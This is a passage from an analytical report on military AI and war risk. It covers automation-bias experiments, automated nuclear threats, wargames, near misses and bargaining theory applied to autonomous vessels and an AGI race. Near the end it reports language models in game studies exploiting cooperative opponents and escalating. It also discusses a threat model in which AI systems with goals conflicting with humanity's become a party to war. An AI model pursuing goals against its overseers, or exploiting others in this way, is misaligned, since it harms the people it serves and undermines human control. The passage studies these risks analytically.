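The pattern fits that explanation, but a changed answer isn't necessarily a sign of automation bias, because many of the suggestions were right. Participants also got only 53% of the practice rounds right, barely better than chance, so they had good reason to take advice.

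In 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or younger and had attended university. They separated good AI advice from bad and looked at the easier rounds, in which a careful person could check the aircraft without help. When the AI was wrong in these rounds, cadets had an estimated 8% chance of following it, compared with 18% for the others.

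This is good evidence that the groups differed, but weaker evidence that military training was the reason. The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the civilians. All the cadets also took the test in 2025, when AI tools were far more familiar than in 2022, when all the civilians took it. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and AI background, but they couldn't adjust for the year because neither group was tested in both years.

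Cadets seemed no better at accepting good advice. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, and they call this algorithm aversion. That figure probably overstates distrust. It is based on about as many rounds as there were easy rounds with AI advice, so it seems to include rounds in which the person already agreed with the AI. In those rounds, someone who kept a correct answer would count as having rejected the advice.

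The cadets' 8% is weak evidence for replacing the 10% acceptance rate that A's analyst invented, because the cadets were answering a survey, in no danger, for a bonus worth 0.1% of their course marks. The experiment provides no evidence about the 40% she assumed for a crisis. However, cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had supposedly been tested extensively. This suggests another weak point, since a supplier that exaggerated its tests could make officers accept more bad advice.

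### Threats that a machine would carry out

Automation can also change what a rival believes. In a game of chicken, a driver who throws the steering wheel out of the car leaves only the other driver able to swerve. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) tested whether a leader could gain the same advantage by handing control of a nuclear launch to a computer.

Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that President Putin had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft there. They then read a more explicit threat from him to respond with at least one nuclear weapon. Depending on the version, either people kept control of the launch or an AI system would launch automatically.

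In a study of 800 members of the British public, people put the chance of nuclear use 12 percentage points higher under the automated threat than under the human-controlled one. They also rated an accidental launch 13 points more likely. The share strongly opposed to defying Russia rose from 11% to 20%. A second study, with about 1,060 people, left out a sentence saying that the computer would make the final decision. The automated threat was still more believable, but its effect on willingness to defy Russia was no longer statistically significant.

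Schwartz and Horowitz then surveyed 117 British members of parliament, who read both versions. The MPs thought nuclear use about equally likely, at 39.1% for the automated threat and 38.5% for the other. Yet their support for defying Russia was about nine points lower when the threat was automated. The researchers suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or may have found it easier to justify backing down.

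The evidence that automation makes threats more effective is therefore mixed, and the scenario favoured that conclusion by telling participants that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on. A would struggle to confirm anything similar about B's software.

B might still be tempted to announce that its vessels will fire automatically. If A did the same and neither side could halt a response, the last figure in the event tree would become 100%. Expected escalations would rise from 0.004 to 0.04 a year in peacetime and from 0.144 to 0.48 in a crisis.

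Players in a wargame used automation in much this way, signalling resolve by changing how much autonomy their systems had. RAND, a US research organisation, ran the game for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), which examines conventional conflicts between forces with AI and autonomous systems. In the game, the speed of these systems led to inadvertent escalation. The results also suggested that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, which fits the doubt about using A's vessels as a tripwire.

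People in a wargame can invent moves that a survey doesn't offer, so RAND's game is good evidence that players may use autonomy as a signal. But RAND calls the report exploratory, and its game can't show how often such signals would lead to fighting. Larger sets of games can produce rates, though only for the people who played them. Schwartz and Horowitz cite experiments by Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer in which some groups could use a cyber weapon against a rival's nuclear command system. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of those groups launched a nuclear attack.

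Random assignment would also help identify causes. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes games from early 2023 in which players with at least ten years of national security experience received different amounts of information about a rival's use of AI. With enough games, this design can separate the effect of the information from differences between the players.

### What one near miss can prove

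On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported an American nuclear strike. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the warning false and did not pass it up the chain of command. Schwartz and Horowitz write that a report from him could have led Soviet leaders to order immediate retaliation.

Petrov's case proves that a warning system in service can report a nuclear attack that isn't happening, and that an officer can overrule it. It is almost no evidence of how often officers would do the same. Even if 95% of officers in his position would have passed the warning on, he could have been the one in 20 who didn't. If passing the warning on counts as a failure, a single success rules out only failure rates above 95%, at 95% confidence.

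The incident also doesn't prove that Petrov prevented a war. Barrett and colleagues class it as roughly a second-stage alarm that didn't reach the third stage. If he had reported the alarm, his superiors might have doubted it too, or waited for radar to confirm it. His decision was one branch point in the tree, and nobody knows the probabilities at the later ones.

The known near misses are not a fair sample either. According to Barrett and colleagues, NORAD has not released its false-alarm rates since the mid-1980s. Governments may also be more willing to discuss an incident in which an officer showed good judgement than one in which luck prevented disaster.

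In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, Iran Air Flight 655. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that information. If A trained its officers only on Petrov's example, they might learn to distrust the machine even when it was right.

Near misses are most useful for finding gaps in the other methods. A's analyst can check whether her event tree contains the path each near miss followed. A tree that starts only from false alarms would leave out the Vincennes case, in which the machine gave the correct answer and people overruled it.

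### Choosing a method

Each method handles the adversary's goals differently, and some leave them out.

| Method | Question it answers | Inputs | Main weakness | Treatment of adversary goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event and fault trees | How likely is a known path to disaster, and which step matters? | A probability for each step | Steps that depend on each other, and guesses for rare events | Usually none, unless the analyst adds a deliberate attack |
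| STPA | Which orders could be unsafe, even if nothing breaks? | A diagram of orders and feedback | No probabilities or ranking | Attacks can appear as causes, without motives |
| Experiments and wargames with people | How do people respond to a machine's advice, speed or threats? | Participants, a scenario and, for experiments, random assignment | Low stakes, and often few experienced participants | The designer sets them, or players interpret them |
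| Near misses | What has already gone wrong, and what stopped it? | Records and testimony | Few cases, selectively known | Investigators infer them afterwards |
| Model wargames | What might an AI adviser recommend, and what changes its advice? | A model, a prompt and rules | Results depend heavily on the goal and rules | The designer writes them into the prompt |

A's analyst could start with STPA and near misses, which can reveal paths she would otherwise leave out of a tree. She could then build the tree and use experiments for the steps that involve people, with separate figures for peace and crisis. Model wargames would help with the step where a machine recommends an alert, if the model, prompt and rules match those A will use.

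A doesn't need a reliable estimate of the overall escalation rate to choose a safeguard. The rate is found by multiplying the figures for each step, so halving any one of them halves the rate, whatever the others are. A could compare the cost of halving false alarms with the cost of halving the share of responses that nobody stops, perhaps with a direct line to B's headquarters. She would have to check that the safeguard leaves the other steps unchanged, since officers who get fewer false alarms may believe more of them.

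## What do general theories of war predict about military AI?

Fighting harms both sides, so two governments that can roughly foresee how a war would end could agree to that outcome in advance. When they fail to, political scientists mostly blame hidden information and promises that nobody can enforce. Military AI could make both problems worse. Cheaper weapons aren't enough to start a war by themselves, but they narrow the range of agreements that both governments would prefer to war, so a smaller misjudgment could lead them to fight.

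### The range of peaceful settlements

In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, showed when such an agreement exists. Let x be A's share of the strait, from 0 to 1. If there is a war, A wins the whole strait with probability p, and the war costs A and B the amounts cA and cB. By fighting, A can expect

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − cA = p − cA,

and B can expect 1 − p − cB. A prefers a settlement to war if x is above p − cA. B, which gets 1 − x, prefers it if x is below p + cB. Both therefore prefer peace when

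p − cA < x < p + cB.

The bargaining range is the set of peaceful settlements that both sides prefer to war. If A has a 0.6 chance of winning and war costs each side 0.1, A's share of the prize can lie anywhere between 0.5 and 0.7. The width of the range is always the sum of the two costs, so if autonomous weapons cut them to 0.03 each, the range narrows to between 0.57 and 0.63 but doesn't vanish. Fearon measures these costs relative to the value of the prize, so a cost of 0.03 could reflect either a war that does little damage or a prize that is worth a lot.

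Better weapons don't close the range either. If new software raised A's chance of winning to 0.8, with costs of 0.1 for each side, the range would run from 0.7 to 0.9. A would demand more, and B would do better to give way than to fight, provided it knew the odds.

The derivation assumes that there is one true chance of winning, that leaders don't enjoy gambling, and that A and B can divide the prize. It also treats each state as a single calculating decision-maker, which Pakistan in the 2000s was not. An islet is hard to divide, but Robert Powell argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that this matters less than it seems. A war over the islet is like a lottery in which both sides also lose something by fighting. If A and B drew lots with the same odds as the war, they would expect 0.6 and 0.4 instead of 0.5 and 0.3. The obstacle is that the loser might refuse to accept the result.

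### Why cheaper war can be more likely

The costs of war can also let two sides settle when they disagree about who would win. Suppose A puts its own chance of winning at 0.65 and B puts its own at 0.45, which add up to 1.1. With costs of 0.1 each, A wants a share of at least 0.55 and B would concede up to 0.65, so they can still settle. With costs of 0.03 each, A wants at least 0.62 and B would concede at most 0.58, so they cannot settle.

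Fearon argues that fully rational leaders with the same information would reach the same estimate, so if they disagree, one must know something the other doesn't. Military AI creates many such differences in knowledge. For example, one side can count the other's boats by satellite but can't tell how many of them the other's software can coordinate at once.

In his simplest model of the problem, A takes part of the strait by fait accompli. Suppose A doesn't know how good B's software is. If it's good, A would win a war with probability 0.55, and if it's poor, with probability 0.65. A thinks the two cases are equally likely. A can take so little that B accepts in either case, or take more, in which case B fights if its software is good.

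| A's payoff | Costs of 0.1 each | Costs of 0.03 each |
|---|---|---|
| Small grab, which B always accepts | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Large grab, if B's software is poor and B accepts | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Large grab, if B's software is good and B fights | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Large grab, on average | 0.60 | 0.60 |

When war would be very harmful to both sides, A does better with the small grab, and nobody fights. If war becomes harmless enough, the large grab is better for A, and the chance of war jumps from zero to one half. This happens because B is readier to fight, which reduces what A can take safely, and because A loses less if its gamble fails.

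This result depends on what A is unsure about. If A knew the odds of winning and was unsure only how much B would suffer in a war, halving the harm to both sides would leave A's choice unchanged, because the gains and losses from gambling would shrink together. The risk of war would rise only if the harm to A fell faster than the harm to B. The effect of new weapons therefore depends on which side they spare more harm and whether anyone can still estimate the odds.

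If A asked B how good its software is, B would give whatever answer leads to the smallest grab, true or not, so A would learn nothing. Fearon's example is July 1914. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Germany's leaders gave such warnings little weight because they knew that Russia had a reason to bluff. Three days before the warning, Germany's foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". B might also want to hide good software, since a demonstration could show A how to defeat it.

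Costly signals are more believable. Fearon's examples include building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, stationing soldiers abroad and making public commitments that would be embarrassing to break. Some of these work because they raise the risk of war, which a bluffer would avoid. Uncrewed vessels may weaken this kind of signal. If A sends 40 uncrewed boats that cost little to move, B learns less about A's willingness to fight than it would from one crewed frigate.

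### Promises that a stronger state would break

Better information wouldn't prevent every war. Powell gives the example of Britain, which kept bargaining with Hitler because it was unsure whether any acceptable concession would satisfy him. After Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in 1939, Britain became more confident that none would, and it went to war once much of its uncertainty was gone.

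Powell explains such cases as commitment problems, in which a settlement fails because a side can't be trusted to keep it later. Suppose the strait is worth 1 in each of six periods, and that a war settles who controls it for all remaining periods, with a one-off loss of 0.1 to each side. B's chance of winning is 0.4 now but will fall to 0.1 after the first period, when A's new fleet arrives.

If B fights now, it can expect 0.4 × 6 − 0.1 = 2.3. If it waits, it can get at most the whole prize in the first period, which is 1. From then on, A could expect 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 = 4.4 by fighting, so it won't settle for less, and B can get at most 5 − 4.4 = 0.6. Peace therefore gives B at most 1.6. If A dictates the later terms, B gets only what it could expect from fighting then, and its total falls to 1.4. Both totals are below 2.3, so B does better to attack now.

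A deal that gave A 3.6 and B 2.4 over the six periods would leave both sides better off than an immediate war, from which A can expect only 3.5. A would agree to this deal now but would have reason to break it later. Even if B took the whole prize in the first period, A would still have to give B another 1.4 later, and by then A could get 4.4 by fighting instead of the 3.6 in the agreement. B can foresee this, so the deal fails. Powell's general condition for this kind of breakdown is that the shift in power exceeds what peace saves. Here the shift raises A's war payoff by 0.9, from 3.5 to 4.4, and peace saves 0.2.

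The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. If B's chance of winning fell by 0.06 each period and reached 0.1 only in the last one, peace could give B as much as 2.5, so B would have no reason to attack. A might therefore make itself safer by bringing its fleet into service gradually, if B could verify the schedule.

Powell finds the same mechanism in wars that begin because striking first is an advantage. Both sides would prefer a settlement to war, but neither can trust the other not to attack. Suppose A would win with probability 0.7 if it fired first and 0.5 if B did. If war costs each side 0.1, A won't accept a share below 0.6 and B won't let A have more than 0.6, so no settlement is safe from a surprise attack. With costs of 0.03, a difference of only 0.06 in A's chance of winning between firing first and firing second would have the same effect.

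### Hidden software, sudden upgrades and cheap boats

In the models Powell discusses, power often shifts because one economy grows faster than another, which takes years. A software update could change a fleet's fighting ability overnight. A might avoid a preventive attack by keeping the update secret, since B can't act to prevent a shift it doesn't expect. But secrecy would leave B overestimating its chances of winning, which can also lead to war.

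A short lead can be as dangerous as a lasting one. Suppose B's chance of winning falls to 0.1 in the second period, then returns to 0.4 when its engineers catch up. A would know that its advantage was about to end. It could expect 4.4 from fighting in the second period, while B could credibly offer it at most 3.5 for peace. B would foresee that attack and prefer to fight in the first period. The example assumes that A can win a war within a single period, which is doubtful if the lead lasts only a month. Governments also may not know how long a lead will last. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that this uncertainty makes leaders less likely to gamble on one, in an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection commissioned by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House.

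The claim that force will become cheaper still rests mostly on forecasts. Homeland Security News Wire's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* summarises a January 2026 RAND report by Zachary Burdette and six colleagues, who expect large numbers of cheap uncrewed systems to gain a growing cost advantage over expensive ones for some tasks. They also expect AI to help militaries find forces faster and hide their own through deception. If both sides invest in deception, each will find it harder to estimate its chances of winning. If the costs of fighting also fall, a smaller disagreement about those chances could make war look better than a settlement.

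RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?*, a dissertation submitted in August 2023 and published in July 2026, applies game theory to autonomous weapons by modeling two major powers in a confrontation over a third country. It finds that these weapons may make war more likely by improving the prospects of success, lowering the economic costs of war and increasing the political benefits of fighting. None of these effects is guaranteed, and each would give US competitors only a marginal incentive to use force.

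In Fearon's model, better prospects of success change what a state can demand, but they lead to war only if the other side doesn't know about them or fears what will follow. Both conditions are more likely when the target is a third country, because the attacker has to guess whether the other major power will defend it.

Based on that guess, the dissertation recommends that the United States use technology to improve its chances of winning and to lower the cost of mobilising, rather than to make fighting economically cheaper, because the first two uses would make its commitment to defend the third country more credible. This advice conflicts slightly with Fearon's account of signals. If A can mobilise cheaply, B should think A more likely to show up, but should also learn less from seeing A's boats arrive. A could recover some of the signal by sending a crewed ship with them.

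The dissertation found that robotic technology had no significant effect on Russian public support for a military intervention in a proposed scenario. Moral arguments affected support most. This is some evidence against the fear that the public will accept any war that robots fight, but it covers only one country and one scenario, and leaders could still find such a war easier to start.

### Would a race for advanced AI end in war?

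The theory's most alarming application is to artificial general intelligence (AGI). In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Karl Mueller of RAND defines AGI as AI that can do a broad range of complex, important tasks better or more efficiently than people and can improve itself. Suppose the first country to build it could disarm its rivals or outgrow them all. Nobody could then punish that country for breaking its earlier promises, so its rivals would have little reason to trust a pledge to share the benefits. A rival that would accept a fair share might attack before AGI is built because it couldn't be sure of getting one. This is Powell's example with a much larger shift in power, and it implies a significant risk of a war to stop the leader. Miles Brundage warns in the same collection that a state which believes a rival is close to neutralising its deterrent may feel an "imperative to strike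 first".

The race for AGI mainly raises the danger of preventive attacks, which are made in the belief that fighting now is better than fighting later. People often call a war that starts this way pre-emptive, but strictly, a pre-emptive attack is meant to land before an attack the other side is about to make.

In a chapter for the collection, written thirty years after his article on bargaining, Fearon disputes the size of the shift. To overturn the present nuclear balance, AGI would have to make possible either a first strike that destroyed all of an opponent's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at the same time, in an operation that nobody could rehearse. If there were 100 such targets and an independent 99% chance of destroying each, the chance of destroying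 them all would be 37%. A defence would have to stop decoys, missiles that change course unpredictably, underwater drones and smuggled bombs. Fearon expects a threatened state to keep adding to these methods.

In Powell's terms, a nuclear-armed rival would keep most of its bargaining power, and war would cost both sides far more. In the six-period example, B would stop preferring war if each side's cost rose from 0.1 to more than 0.45, which is less than half the strait's value for one period. Losing several cities would far exceed that. Fearon therefore sees little reason to panic or attack if another state might reach AGI first. He worries more that AGI would help individuals and small groups make biological or chemical weapons and spread distrust.

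Mueller thinks war unlikely for a different reason. For AI to cause a war, it has to give leaders a motive to use force, and deterrence has to fail. He argues that discussion often focuses on the motive. Hostility between states has always been common, but wars between them have been rare, particularly in the past 80 years, and leaders tend to avoid risks they know are large. China might also prefer to let American companies build AGI and then put it to better use, in which case an attack would be counterproductive. Mueller had reached the same conclusion in July 2025 with Burdette and two other RAND colleagues, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak, in a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article titled *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*.

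The record Mueller relies on is reassuring about ordinary rivalries, but it offers less evidence about the rare case in which a state expects to lose nearly everything by waiting. Mueller himself cites Japan, which began a disastrous war in 1941 out of strategic desperation. Chinese leaders who faced a decisive loss in the AI race could plausibly feel the same desperation.

Whether bargaining can work depends largely on how fast the shift would come. Mueller didn't expect AGI before the 2030s and assumed that armies and economies would need more than a few years to absorb it. Brundage expected AI to be capable of most economically valuable computer work by 2027. Even if Brundage's date is more accurate, slow adoption could spread the shift over enough years for bargaining. Fearon similarly argues that military inventions need factories, training and thousands of small decisions before they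 change a battle.

But leaders act on what they believe about the shift, and they may be wrong. If China's leaders thought that an American company was about to make their nuclear weapons useless, Fearon's reasons for doubting it would reduce the risk of war only if those leaders accepted them. Mueller therefore advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI could do, though he concedes that companies seeking investment have strong reasons to do so.

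Openness about real progress could have mixed effects. Sarah Kreps argues in the same collection that the main danger is a long period when nobody knows how capable a rival's AI is, so faster, more transparent development could be safer. Openness would help if the rivals were wrongly afraid of each other, but if a large shift in power really was coming, more information could convince the weaker side to attack, as it convinced Britain to stop bargaining with Hitler.

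Reassurance also conflicts with defence. Mueller discusses leaving AI data centres open to attack, so that a rival could punish their owner for misusing its lead. That would make the owner's promises more credible but also make a preventive attack easier. He recommends starting with measures that avoid this conflict, such as backup capacity and better ways of tracing an attack to its source.

Small attacks are harder to deter than wars. A state could sabotage a chip factory, corrupt a model or kill a researcher and hope that nobody found out who did it. Such an attack would probably do less damage than a missile strike, but it could still escalate if investigators traced it. The difficulty of deterring small attacks matters more for a threat model than the low probability of a great-power war, because a rival could reasonably fear war and still order sabotage.

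Fearon's reassurance about nuclear weapons also applies to little of what could happen in the strait. He accepts that the first states to use AI well in battle might seize marginal territory, as Azerbaijan's early use of drones helped it to conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. An islet that neither side would risk a nuclear war over is that kind of territory. He guesses that AI will generally favour the defender, because an attacker has to cross open ground under more accurate fire. He also expects both sides to worry that the other has hacked their systems, which could make each less willing to begin a complicated operation. These last two arguments don't apply to an unguarded islet, because no one is defending it and landing twenty men there isn't complicated.

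## Where do general theories of war stop being a guide to machine decision systems?

Bargaining theory is a good guide to why two governments might fail to settle, but a poor guide to what a particular machine will do. It has become the standard account of war. Lake and Wan (2025), in *Paradigm Shift*, report that in widely used textbooks it has displaced the older view that states fight because they want to gain something. They also credit it with explaining civil wars, insurgencies and terrorism in the same terms as wars between states. They see its main challenge as coming from doubts about whether decision-makers are rational.

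### The state as a single mind

Fearon noted that "rational unitary-actor explanations" would be a more accurate label for his subject. He set aside cases in which leaders enjoy the benefits of a war while the population suffers the losses, though he thought these cases very important in practice.

The Iraq War of 2003 is a hard test of this simplification. In *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory*, Lake (2010) accepts that the United States and Iraq had a real commitment problem, but argues that it couldn't be solved for two reasons outside the theory. The Bush administration already believed that Saddam Hussein was uniquely evil, and Saddam was trying to signal to several audiences at once. He wanted Iran and Iraq's potentially rebellious Shia majority to fear that he might have weapons of mass destruction, and that same possibility alarmed Washington.

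Debs and Monteiro (2013), in *What Caused the Iraq War?*, reply that a rational state could have made the same choice. A simplified version of their argument is that a preventive war pays if

q × S > C,

where q is the chance that the other side is secretly arming, S is the harm if it succeeds, and C is the cost of the war. Suppose that S was 100 and C was 5 for Iraq. A 6% suspicion would then justify an attack. North Korea could have done great damage with conventional weapons, and its nuclear weapons would have changed less. With S at 50 and C at 40, an attack would require a suspicion above 80%. The figures are invented, but they show why the United States might attack the country without a weapons programme and leave alone the one that had it.

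Replying to Debs and Monteiro, Lake objects that the administration left out the cost of governing Iraq after the war. If that cost added 25 to C, the required suspicion would rise from 5% to 30%. He also argues that officials were convinced Iraq was arming, so uncertainty can't explain the war. Debs and Monteiro respond that officials weren't sure Iraq was arming but couldn't rule it out. They add that misperceptions were not necessary for the war and so did not really cause it.

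Even if they are right about that, Lake's objection matters more for a threat model. A's analyst has to estimate q, S and C as B's leaders see them, but the theory takes all three as given. Debs and Monteiro concede that it cannot explain where preferences come from. Saddam's problem could also recur in the strait. B might refuse to reveal when its vessels will fire because it wants to deter C, and that secrecy could frighten A.

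Machines could make a state even less like a single mind. In *Computer says, “war”*, the introduction to a special issue on AI and the decision to go to war, Erskine and Miller (2026) describe two ways software could affect that decision. Automated self-defence could start a fight without a human decision, and decision support could shape what leaders believe before they choose. In both cases, a rival that expects human fear and restraint may misread what it faces. One article in the issue describes a hypothetical autonomous underwater vehicle that cannot recognise a warning shot.

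The advice may also conflict. Erskine and Miller note that the United States has 18 intelligence organisations, many of them rivals, and expect them to develop separate AI systems. A president could receive several machine assessments, or one that blends them. Conflicting advice could leave a state without stable preferences. Suppose, for example, that three offices in B's government, each with its own adviser, rank the options as follows.

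| Office | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navy | Blockade | Patrol | Withdraw |
| Foreign ministry | Patrol | Withdraw | Blockade |
| President's staff | Withdraw | Blockade | Patrol |

If any two offices can overrule the third, blockade beats patrol, patrol beats withdrawal, and withdrawal beats blockade. Each office's preferences are consistent, but B's choice depends on which two options the offices compare last.

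The special issue identifies such dangers better than it shows how common they are. Erskine and Miller call direct AI contributions to war decisions imminent but accept that this is speculative. Their contributors disagree about the effects. One argues that reliance on AI will weaken a state's ability to learn and its response to outside criticism, while another thinks it could help tired commanders by narrowing their options.

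Bargaining theorists can answer much of this by modeling the people inside the state. Lake and Wan cite work on leaders, public opinion and the elites who advise leaders, each with their own incentives. This approach works less well for software that gives different answers to the same question, as the models in the Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark often did. An analyst can represent such software as a set of probabilities, but she has to estimate them by running it many times.

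### When a third state can fight

Fearon's two main explanations for war, hidden information and untrustworthy promises, both assume two sides. Gallop (2016) models three states with full information and unbreakable agreements in *More dangerous than dyads*, and finds that they may still fight.

His result applies to disputes over a common rule, such as how open the strait should be to foreign warships. On a scale from 0 (closed) to 1 (fully open), state A wants 0, B wants 0.1 and C wants 1. All three are equally strong, and whoever wins a war sets the rule. Each state's loss is the distance between the rule and the one it wants, plus the harm it suffers from any war it fights. That harm is 0.05 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.35 for C.

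- If A fights B alone, the average result is 0.05. After adding its cost, A prefers war to any rule above 0.1.
- If C fights A alone, the average result is 0.5. After subtracting its cost, C prefers war to any rule below 0.15.

No rule satisfies both. War is too damaging to C for it to rescue B, and too damaging to B for it to join a war between A and C. Yet any two of the three could reach a settlement if the third did not exist.

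Now suppose that cheaper weapons cut C's cost of war to 0.25. Helping B becomes worthwhile for C, so A would face a three-way war if it attacked B. The average result of that war is 0.37, so A would accept any rule up to about 0.42. C now demands at least 0.25, which leaves room for a settlement. Lowering C's cost of war therefore opens a bargaining range, although in a war between two states lower costs narrow it.

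Records of past disputes seem to support Gallop's warning. About 15% of disputes with more than two parties became wars, and about 10% of those with exactly three, compared with 2% of those between two states. This doesn't prove that a third party causes war, because serious disputes attract more states, and some states may join only once fighting looks likely.

The two-sided theory still holds in some cases. Gallop finds that a peaceful division always exists if three states with full information and binding agreements are only dividing a prize. The danger also shrinks if allies fight much better together than apart, because two of the states then behave more like one side. A's analyst therefore has to ask what the dispute is about. The states could divide the fishing grounds around the islet, but a rule on warships would bind all of them. For such a rule, she has to check six possible attacks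 instead of two, and each depends on whether the remaining state would join.

### Causes without dates

In *War Is in the Error Term* (1999), the political scientist Erik Gartzke argued that the theory itself implies war will be hard to predict. An error term is the part of a statistical forecast that the measured variables do not explain. As Lake and Wan summarise the point, if the states in a crisis cannot know each other's private information, outside observers cannot know it either.

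In the earlier example of the large grab, with war costs of 0.03 each, A gambled that B's software was poor, and the chance of war was one half. Suppose everyone can see that A has bought 20 more boats, which raise its chance of winning by 0.1 whether B's software is good or poor. A demands 0.1 more and B is willing to concede 0.1 more, so any settlement gives A 0.1 more, but the chance of war is still one half. Whether war occurs depends on the quality of B's software, which only B knows.

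Machine decision systems can have flaws that even their operators don't know about. B's engineers may not know that their vessels misread a certain radar reflection until one of the vessels fires. Gartzke's argument concerns private information, but this uncertainty would remain even if B told A everything it knew. B can, however, test its software thousands of times to estimate how often the error occurs. Uncertainty about a leader's resolve is harder to measure because nobody can put the leader through the same crisis repeatedly.

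The best reply to Gartzke is that analysts can often see how dangerous a situation is even when they can't predict when a war will start. In the same example, cutting the costs from 0.1 to 0.03 raised the chance of war from zero to one half. Debs and Monteiro similarly say that theories rarely predict particular events, but they expect preventive war to become more likely as a state grows less able to detect a rival's arming. By that standard, an arms race in software is worrying because new code is hard to observe.

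### Ninety-five wars

People usually guard against an alarming story by checking base rates, the frequencies of past events. *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars* (2018), by the computer scientist Aaron Clauset, analyses the record of 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, or about one every two years.

That is enough to estimate how often a war starts somewhere in the world, but the estimated chance of war in the strait depends on which cases it is compared with. If every war involved one random pair of the roughly 18,900 pairs of states today, A and B would face a chance of about one in 36,000 each year. But they are neighbours in a dispute, and 2% of two-party disputes in Gallop's figures became wars. Neither figure is based on states whose armed boats react to each other in minutes.

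The record of wars also grows too slowly to reveal the effect of machines. If machines doubled the worldwide rate of war, ten years of data would have only about a 60% chance of showing a statistically significant increase, even if the old rate were known exactly. If they raised the rate by 20%, it would take about 175 years of data to have the same chance. Similarly, Clauset found that the relative calm since 1945 would have to last another 100 to 140 years to count as a statistically significant trend. The rarity of war over the past 80 years, which Mueller cites, is therefore weaker evidence of a lasting change than it sounds.

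None of the wars Clauset studied was fought between opposed machine decision systems. Russia and Ukraine have since used partly autonomous drones against each other, but people had started that war years earlier. Their war can provide evidence about how such weapons perform, but not about whether two patrolling fleets would start a war by themselves.

The argument that the causes of war need not change with weapons is persuasive for B's incentives, which are still those of people. Bargaining theory already covers guerrillas and great powers, so a new kind of boat shouldn't invalidate it. But the theory doesn't help the analyst estimate how often B's vessels will mistake a fishing boat for an attacker. She has to guess, though she can still check her guesses against old base rates. If her tree implied a 30% chance of war every year, she would have to explain why the strait is so much more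 dangerous than most disputes.

### Models that have read Schelling

The economist Thomas Schelling argued that a threat gains credibility when a state visibly limits its own freedom to back down. Payne reports that his tournament supported this idea, as well as Kahn's ideas on escalation and Jervis's on misperception. But the models had probably learned from many descriptions of all three, so their behaviour may be imitation, which wouldn't confirm that the theories are right.

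Payne's design adds to the problem because he based its escalation ladder on Kahn, its separation of signals from actions on Schelling, and its self-assessments on Jervis. He also asks whether models explicitly cite the theories or just act in line with them. The answer would be useful, but a model can copy a pattern from the theories without citing them.

Some evidence suggests that the models are not simply copying. When both sides in Payne's games had high credibility, conflict sped up instead of being deterred. Payne also sees parallels with an earlier study of nearly 32,000 decisions in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate than if they both betray. In that study, Google's model exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's kept cooperating even when this was disastrous. Similar behavior in such different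 settings suggests a more general cause than recall of the Cold War. However, the tournament's scoring rewarded escalation, and the prisoner's dilemma is one of the most written-about games, so the models may have been copying there too.

A better test would use cases in which the familiar story gives the wrong answer. The game used earlier for Hobbesian fear can supply them. Suppose attacking carries a penalty of 4 and the opponent has an 80% chance of attacking. If the gain from attacking a peaceful side is 2 and the loss from being caught unprepared is 6, attacking is better by 2 − 4 + (6 − 2) × 0.8 = 1.2. If the gain and loss are swapped, attacking is worse by the same amount. Researchers could give a model both versions, each presented once as a military crisis and once as an unfamiliar problem with neutral wording.

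| Version | Better move | Model that works from the payoffs | Model that repeats the story of fear leading to attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis, gain 2 and loss 6 | Attack | Attacks | Attacks |
| Crisis, gain 6 and loss 2 | Hold back | Holds back | Attacks |
| Neutral, gain 2 and loss 6 | Aggressive | Aggressive | No steady pattern |
| Neutral, gain 6 and loss 2 | Peaceful | Peaceful | No steady pattern |

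When the theory and the payoffs favour the same move, as in the top row, the game can't distinguish the two models, but the game in the second row can. A model that held back in both crisis versions might instead be following its training to avoid harm. The researchers would need to invent new rules and payoffs for each run, because a model could recognise a disguised textbook game.

Imitation may still be good enough for prediction. If B's adviser copies Schelling, A's analyst can learn something about the adviser by reading Schelling. Human officers learn strategy from books too. The danger is a situation the books don't cover. Cold War writers said much about what killing an enemy's soldiers means, but little about sinking an uncrewed boat. An imitator could treat the sinking as an act of war or as property damage, depending on which old case the sinking happened to resemble.

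### Machines as a party to the war

The fullest extension of bargaining theory treats the machine as one of the sides. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* sets three conditions: the AI systems have goals that conflict with humanity's, they can reason strategically, and they have roughly human-level power. Much weaker systems would pose little risk, and much stronger ones would have no reason to bargain. The systems must also be able to act together well enough to compete with states, though they don't need a government.

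Today's military systems meet these conditions only in part.

| Condition | Patrol vessel | Language-model adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting goals | Its objective can differ from what A wants, as when it blocks a fishing harbour | Its goal comes mostly from the prompt, though it may represent that goal wrongly |
| Strategic reasoning | Limited to predicting nearby vessels | Present in wargames, but uneven |
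| Human-level power | No, it can steer and shoot | Broad abilities, but it acts through the people who follow its advice |
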